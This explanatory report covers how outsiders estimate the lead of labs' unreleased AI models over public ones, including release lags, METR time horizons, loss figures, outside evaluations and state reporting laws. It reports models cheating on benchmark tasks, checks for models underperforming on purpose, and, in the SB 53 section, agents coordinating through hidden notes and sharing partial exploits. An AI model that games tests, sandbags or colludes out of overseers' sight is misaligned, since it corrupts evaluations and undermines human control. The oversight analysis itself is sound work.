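A release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a lab and its release to the public. Outsiders can collect release lags from past models and assume that the lag for current unreleased models is about the same. Labs rarely publish the date of first use, so outsiders measure most known lags from some other event.

| Model | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
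| o1 | Method known to exist, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | about 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Public release, April 2025 | nearly 4 months |
| Olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | No release of the same model | unknown |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of its successor, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
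| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results, 1 August 2026 | Public release, early September 2026 | about 5 weeks |

The first two lags come from *How useful is the information you get*, Buck's post on Redwood Research's blog about what employees know that outsiders do not. He thinks labs now release models faster because they compete harder, and the later rows fit that view.

The choice of dates can matter more than the trend. Mythos Preview appears twice because the public could read about it after six weeks but could use a comparable model only after 15. The lags for o3 and GPT-6 Astra start at OpenAI's first public statement about each model. OpenAI must have had both models before then, so the true lags are longer. The Olympiad model has no end date because, although OpenAI planned to reuse its techniques, nobody can identify the day the public got the model.

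An average of completed lags will also be too short, because it includes only released models. A model that has been awaiting release for eight months does not appear in the data, although it is exactly the kind of model an outsider most wants to know about. The error is especially large when labs have started to hold models back.

### Turning a lag into a capability gap

How much a two-month lag matters depends on how fast models are improving. The usual way to convert the lag into a capability gap uses METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. METR gives a model more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, and runs each one six times. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon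 does not mean the model works alone for two hours, since models usually finish much sooner than people do.

If the horizon doubles every d months, a lab whose internal model is L months ahead of its public one can complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, an internal model two months ahead of the best public one would manage tasks 1.4 times as long, and one six months ahead would manage tasks 2.8 times as long. If the public model could manage 10-hour tasks, the internal one would therefore manage tasks of 14 or 28 hours.

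Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the period since 2019 but 89 days for models since 2024. For models since 2023, METR's later fit gives 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 3.6 months.

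| Doubling time | Factor for a 2-month lag | Factor for a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, since 2019 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 129 days, since 2023 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 3.6 months, November 2026 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 89 days, since 2024 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

For a short lag the choice hardly matters, while for a long one it can double the answer.

The formula's one strength is that it uses only the rate of growth, which is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally cancels out when you divide one horizon by another. However, if METR hired stronger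 people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes steady growth. Suppose a lab is six months ahead, and the doubling time was four months for the first half of that period but two months for the second. The factor is then 2^(3/4 + 3/2), or about 4.8, rather than the 2.8 given by a constant four-month doubling time. Outsiders can measure growth only in released models, so when progress speeds up, they will use an outdated doubling time and underestimate the gap.

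Progress in AI capabilities has sped up more than once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

Forecasters who know this can still underestimate progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a figure she deliberately set slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

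A worse problem is that the tests have too few hard tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, so the human times for the rest are estimates.

The formula can be tested on Mythos Preview. When Anthropic's staff began using it, the best public model was Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, and the public waited three and a half months for a successor to Mythos Preview. With a four-month doubling time, the formula predicts a horizon of 22 hours. METR's estimate for an early version was 17.4 hours, which looks like a fair result for such a crude method. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so any lag from zero to almost nine months would have given a prediction within it.

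METR could not produce a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals a year and a half of progress.

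A factor of 2.8 in task length is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same factor can therefore represent different amounts of improvement, depending on the starting task length.

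The gap between a lab's best internal model and its best public one falls close to zero when the lab releases its best model, then grows until the next release. A single number for the gap is therefore either an average over that cycle or a figure for one particular day.

### Computing power and spending

Outsiders used to estimate a model's ability from the computing power used to train it. This worked reasonably well when labs put nearly all of that computing power into pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the share at 90% to 99% when officials were drafting the EU's AI Act. Since then, labs have relied much more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, which can improve a model a great deal without appearing in an estimate of its pretraining.

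Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish said many of the models needed much less compute than that, and acknowledged that disclosing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

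A rough calculation shows how an outsider could make the mistake. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and probably about two-thirds of its compute goes to R&D. OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing for final training runs in 2024. If Anthropic put the same share into a single final run, the run would cost about $670 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, that would buy nearly 5 × 10^26 operations, about five times Kaplan's upper limit for most models. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same prices, or less than 2% of the quarter's spending.

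The estimate goes wrong when it moves from the company's total spending to a single model, because an outsider cannot see how the lab divides the money. Spending is still relevant. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a lab that quadruples its spending will probably have better models a year later. But an outsider cannot tell from total spending how good the lab's models are now.

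The word "most" in Anthropic's statement also allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. These models matter most for judging the frontier. The statement also covers only released models, so Anthropic may have trained its current internal model with far more compute.

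Labs have recently begun to publish another internal measurement, pretraining loss. It records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures on 22 November, although he recognised that they would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures 12 days later. Both sets included models that nobody outside the labs can use, so outsiders no longer had to guess from spending alone.

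Loss does not reflect anything a lab adds after pretraining. The Chinese AI publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's article, compares OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

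An outsider who knew only the models' losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 well above o3 and seen no difference between GPT-4o and o1. Losses are also useless for comparing companies, because each lab measures them on its own private text. OpenAI, for example, uses a sample of its own code.

### Staff remarks and leaks

In early December 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview with the journalist Ashlee Vance that the company had internal models as good as Gemini 3, the Google model that had just overtaken OpenAI's. He expected OpenAI to release them soon.

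Chen had every reason to say this, since OpenAI's customers, investors and staff were wondering whether it had fallen behind. But the claim was unusually easy to test, because he named a rival model that anyone could use and promised a release soon. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, and METR measured its horizon at 5.9 hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to the model Chen had named, got 6.4 hours the following February, and the uncertainty in both figures is far larger than the difference between them. The claim was therefore about right, at least for software tasks.

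However, outsiders could learn little from Chen's remark about experimental models further from release, because a model that comes out within two weeks of the remark is already a finished product. He also gave only a minimum, so OpenAI might have had something much better than Gemini 3 and preferred not to mention it.

Vaguer remarks are much weaker evidence. If an employee says that the next model is frightening or that people are not ready for it, no later event could show that the remark was false. Employees can also be sincere and still misjudge their own work. Buck notes that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it.

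Leaks tend to be more reliable about the subject of a discovery than about its size. The rumours about encryption, for example, were right that Anthropic had found something but gave no reliable idea of how serious it was. A rumour can still be useful without the details, like the one that led OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems.

A second source helps if it is independent, but ten people repeating the same gossip count as one source. Buck says that some labs are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears about one company from friends at another. An outsider with fewer friends in the industry will usually hear such rumours late and without knowing where they started.

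### Testing a model after its release

Once a model is public, outsiders can repeat the tests the lab reported earlier. The results show how much to trust the lab's next announcement, though they come too late to reveal that model's capabilities before its release.

In the best-known retest, Epoch AI measured o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, after OpenAI had claimed more than 25%. Changes in the model and the test may explain the difference, but anyone who had used OpenAI's score to predict the product's performance would have expected a score more than twice as high as Epoch AI's.

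Labs' claims have held up well on a more ordinary test, GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own measurements for one model from each of eight developers. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

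The comparison could not have detected small exaggerations. Epoch AI's measurements had a standard error of two to three points, so a lab would have had to inflate its score by about five points to stand out. Six of the seven developers that had reported their own scores claimed slightly more than Epoch AI found, by a little over one point on average. This gap could easily be chance, or each lab may have used settings that suited its model. For the eighth developer, Mistral, Epoch AI had to use a score from another tester.

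The two findings are compatible. The GPQA scores were mostly for models customers could use, on questions where extra computing makes a limited difference. OpenAI's FrontierMath score was for a version nobody could buy, on problems where hours of additional work may help a model greatly. Outsiders should therefore be more cautious about the scores that are most informative about unreleased models.

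Retesting also takes time and money. METR needs at least one or two weeks for each model, and its list of horizons did not include Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated the page in May 2026. If the strongest models are missing, an outsider who relies on the list will place the public frontier too low and may overestimate the gap between it and undisclosed capabilities.

### How large the gap is

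Published estimates of how far internal models lead public ones range from about two months to about six. The lower figure fits METR's direct comparison in early 2026, which found a time horizon of about 12 hours for the best public model and at least 16 hours for the best internal one. If time horizons double every four months, that is a lead of at least 1.7 months.

Buck's estimate is similar. He guesses that working at a frontier lab would be about as useful to him as learning everything 2.5 months earlier than he does now, and the employees he asked gave a similar median. But his estimate answers a different question, because it covers everything useful to someone who works on AI safety, and he thinks knowledge of safety techniques matters more than early knowledge of capabilities. He also hears a lot from friends at the labs, so the advantage would be larger for an ordinary outsider.

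Some forum discussions put the gap between internal and public models at six months. That would have been about right for GPT-4, but labs have released most later models sooner. A gap of roughly that size is possible for 2026 if models are compared by the length of task they can complete four times out of five, instead of half the time. On that measure, METR put public models at about 1.5 hours and internal ones at three to four hours, which is a lead of four to nearly six months. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how people define the gap, since an internal model may be only slightly better at what it can sometimes do but much better at what it can do reliably.

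Kaplan's figures allow a more recent estimate for Anthropic. The table gives the scores that 机器之心 reports from his article.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
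| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2 scores between Anthropic's internal models from August and September. If the company's internal scores rose evenly between those two models, it reached Fable 5.2's level around the start of September, about two months before that level became publicly available on 9 November.

OpenAI's losses lead to nearly the same estimate. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released that month. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, the difference of 0.029 equals about 2.2 months of progress.

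These estimates rest on numbers the companies chose to publish. Anthropic was arguing that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development, so it had a reason to show that other measures matter. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its internal lead while asking the public to believe that it was slowing down. Two companies used different measurements and got similar results, which is fairly good evidence that the lead was around two months in November.

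### Whether the gap widened in autumn 2026

The proofs from that autumn are not enough to establish that unreleased models had moved further ahead of public ones, although they gave many people that impression. To show that the gap had widened, someone would have to test public and internal models on the same problems at two different dates. First Proof provided one such comparison, in February, but nobody repeated it in the autumn under the same conditions. OpenAI also used far more computing power for its largest result than any customer would, which widens the gap in achievements even if the models are no further apart in capability.

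Measured in months, the gap does not seem to have grown before the end of November. In the spring, the public waited 15 weeks for a successor to Mythos Preview, but it waited only about nine weeks for a model as good as the one Anthropic had at the start of September.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because the company had not said when it would release the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The public may already have something close to it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's remark that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. If the two models share a base, the lag from the proof to Astra's public release was about ten weeks. But different models can have the same loss, and the one behind the proof may have had very different training afterwards.

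The gap in capability has almost certainly widened, because models now improve more each month. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have been rising nearly twice as fast as they were a year earlier. At that rate, the same two-month lag would cover nearly twice as many points. Cotra and Denain find a much larger change in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has been falling about seven times faster than it did between 2022 and 2025. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, OpenAI's unreleased November model would have been about 16 months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra instead of two. The sevenfold figure overstates how much faster the models' capabilities are improving, since the rise in OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index has not sped up nearly as much.

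Anthropic's pause in general releases will now widen the gap in months as well. Its lead over its own customers was already about three months by 5 December, and will keep growing until the company releases something better than Fable 5.2. Buck had expected competition to keep such gaps short in the near term, unless one company got so far ahead that it no longer needed to hurry. He did not consider that a company might stop releasing models because its filters were too weak. If Anthropic's rivals keep releasing theirs, the public frontier will still advance, and the gap that matters will be between Anthropic's internal model and the best model anyone sells.

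Outsiders could test the mathematical gap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month before it published the 722 manuscripts, so the model could not have learned the answers from them. Outsiders could give it a sample of the problems, without internet access and with about as much computing as the internal model used on each. The share it solved would directly measure how far it trailed the internal model, at least on problems the internal model is known to have solved.

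## Testing of unreleased models by outside evaluators

Estimates from public evidence depend heavily on what a lab chooses to reveal. Outside evaluators, organisations independent of the lab, can sometimes make better estimates because labs let them use models before release. METR's work is the best documented. Other evaluators specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks, and the British and American governments have their own testing institutes.

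### How an evaluator gets access

Outside evaluators need an agreement with the lab before they can test an unreleased model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) said that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

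OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. Those safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Evaluators do not always get the final model. For GPT-4.5, METR had only an earlier snapshot, so its results may not have applied fully to the model customers received.

METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, which helps an evaluator tell whether a model cheated to get a high score or did badly on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but found many instances of cheating.

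OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Sato, who works at METR, later wrote on LessWrong that the published report left out details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that none of this affected the conclusions. Without the checklist details, readers cannot judge for themselves how reassuring OpenAI's answers were.

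Outside evaluators also have to keep information about unreleased models confidential. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see what it writes (METR, 2026). Staff must not use inside knowledge when commenting on labs. Even confirming that METR does not have a certain model counts as a slip, because a listener could use it to work out which models METR does have. Outsiders therefore can't infer much when an evaluator says nothing.

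### How long the tests last

Labs often don't disclose how long evaluators had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles the periods that system cards and evaluators have published. An AI model did much of the research and a person spot-checked it, so there may be some mistakes. The table gives a selection, and the figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from METR.

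| Model | Release | Tester | Testing or access period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK) | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute (UK) | 3 working days |
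| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations, and all of these periods were shorter. For GPT-5, which came closest, METR received a first version four weeks before release and gave OpenAI preliminary results about three weeks later.

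Three working days may be enough for an outside evaluator to run an existing set of questions, but not to design a new experiment. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

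Late testing also gives the lab little time to respond. METR's preliminary results for GPT-5 arrived six days before the release. If they had revealed a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or release the model without investigating the problem properly.

The number of days of access can also overstate how much testing is possible. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that evaluators often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Some said they now had only days to test a model, when they used to have weeks.

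### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried assessing whole companies instead of single products. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, so METR did not have to organise the work around a public release.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The companies could suggest corrections but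 not veto the report.

The companies still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others left. A company was also more likely to leave if it disliked what METR had found, so the published results may be somewhat more reassuring than those of a compulsory exercise would have been.

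Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR said that nothing they redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They could finish projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as when rewriting an existing program or making code run faster. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They succeeded with programs that would take people weeks.

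The agents were much weaker when a task required strategic judgement or a sense of what an opponent might do. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, public evidence and what the companies told it about internal use. Kirgis and colleagues later found a similar weakness in public models.

METR's results do not suggest that the companies had supplied any model far beyond the best publicly documented ones. In METR's comparison that spring, the best internal model's time horizon was at least about a third longer than that of the best public model. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic had publicly documented Mythos Preview, which METR had placed in the same range as that internal model.

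The gap may have been larger, because the internal model was at the limit of what METR could measure reliably. But The Decoder reported that METR thought its tests could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. METR would probably have noticed a model several generations ahead, at least on software tasks.

All this applies only to the models METR received. METR states in its summary that these were the companies' most capable models, but does not say whether the companies formally attested to this or how METR checked it. Testing a model cannot reveal whether a lab has a better one, so an evaluator needs records of what the lab has trained to find out.

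### Working inside a lab

Anthropic later gave METR access to records of this kind. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. An evaluator with all this data would have a good chance of noticing a large model that nobody had mentioned.

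On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given six people from METR company hardware and a place to work, and had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In the White House accord of September 2026, it had pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators.

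Deeper access for evaluators did not give the public more of the evidence. The agreement behind METR's assessment of AI's effect on the pace of research allowed Anthropic's heavy redactions. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress ask to see the unredacted version.

The arrangement let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. METR read a private version of the company's August risk report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

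### What government institutes can test

Britain's AI Security Institute covers more subjects than METR. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society. The institute's autonomy tests include simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers.

To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, the institute builds simulated networks, since a real attack may require many steps across several machines. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them in at least one of ten attempts, according to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*. The result shows that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish, but not that it can do so reliably or against defenders who respond.

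The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It had one week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Government testers may have classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack, but a week gives them little time to use it.

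A government can also influence a release more easily than a non-profit can. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI's description does not show how much testing officials did themselves, so the government's preview may not have been an independent test.

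### Why testing may miss something

Labs give outside evaluators access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". METR acknowledged this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report. METR said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It had also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and accepted some redactions without contesting them.

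Money is a smaller problem, since the labs do not pay METR, which is funded mainly by donations and can't accept any from frontier labs' employees. METR has also published findings that a lab would not have wanted, such as its May 2026 judgment that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. Dependence on the labs therefore seems more likely to soften METR's reports than to reverse their conclusions.

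Tests that have become too easy are a more immediate weakness. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR had been unable to estimate a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other models, but it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

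Outside evaluators have come to rely more on the labs' own numbers. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests supplemented this evidence, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator that depends on a lab's scores is no longer measuring the model independently, even when those scores are accurate and very useful.

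Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a tougher cybersecurity benchmark would need serious software flaws that nobody had published. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and might stay useful only until the next generation of models.

Even a good test goes out of date quickly. METR published its Frontier Risk Report nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If time horizons doubled every four months, the best models could by then manage tasks about 1.4 times as long as at the end of that period. By August, when METR began its next assessment, at Anthropic, they could have managed tasks about 2.3 times as long. A lab may have trained and started using several models between the two assessments.

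Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training instead of just before release, because a dangerous model could do harm while it is still inside the lab. Earlier testing would reduce the delay, but evaluators would need to be present for months and would need harder tests and a continuing right to see each new model.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an outside audit of a lab's safety and security deserves. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest.

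The table applies the levels to the question of whether a lab has shared its strongest model, which METR's report left partly open. The last column is illustrative and not part of the proposal.

| Level | How the proposal describes it | Evidence that a lab has nothing stronger |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of practice in January 2026 and a starting point for frontier AI generally | Tests of the model supplied, plus the lab's word that it is the strongest |
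| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies, with more non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Interviews with training staff, a list of internal models and records of how the lab divides its compute |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, with fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Training logs that auditors collect themselves and compare with the use of the lab's chips |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, but strong enough to rule out significant deception | Tamper-proof records of all the lab's computing, including machines it rents |

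By this measure, METR's work inside Anthropic was probably close to AAL-2 on the questions it covered. The step to AAL-3 is large because an auditor who reads a lab's records can catch mistakes and careless claims, but could miss a model the lab deliberately left out of them.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A new model could trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring could cover the time between reviews. To stop labs from choosing lenient auditors, they recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a separate body to oversee the auditors. They also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. For example, METR now employs Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025. Some of Brundage's co-authors are at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from such a system.

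In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. She argues that labs' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. In her view, evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much evidence as possible. Other labs could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could judge the evaluator's work.

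Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication can't be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret. The Anthropic assessment supports both positions. METR needed non-public information to reach its conclusions, but the redactions prevented other researchers from checking its judgement.

Whether a lab has trained a more capable model than the one it supplied is a factual question, and an auditor with the right records could check it without publishing anything that would help a competitor. Whether a model is safe is too vague a question to audit well today.

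## Legal duties to report on unreleased models

Outside evaluators can study an unreleased model only if the lab gives them access. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports on the risks of models that only a lab's staff use, though most of this information goes to officials in confidence. US federal policy still relies on labs to volunteer such information.

### California's SB 53

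The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. A company is a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue was over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

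A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

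The company can choose another reasonable reporting schedule by telling the office in writing. In its reports, it does not have to name its models, say when staff began using them or describe what they can do. The duty to assess the risk comes from a different clause, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use.

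The public can read the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. A company must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, but only when it makes the model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, even if it involved only internal use. Theft of an unreleased model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

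OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have triggered a legal duty to report. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays an account by OpenAI researchers that traces the incident to May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up work. There were no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion, so the duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way.

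The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so a penalty would matter mainly for the bad publicity.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same confidential summaries. The summaries go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for more detail without a new law.

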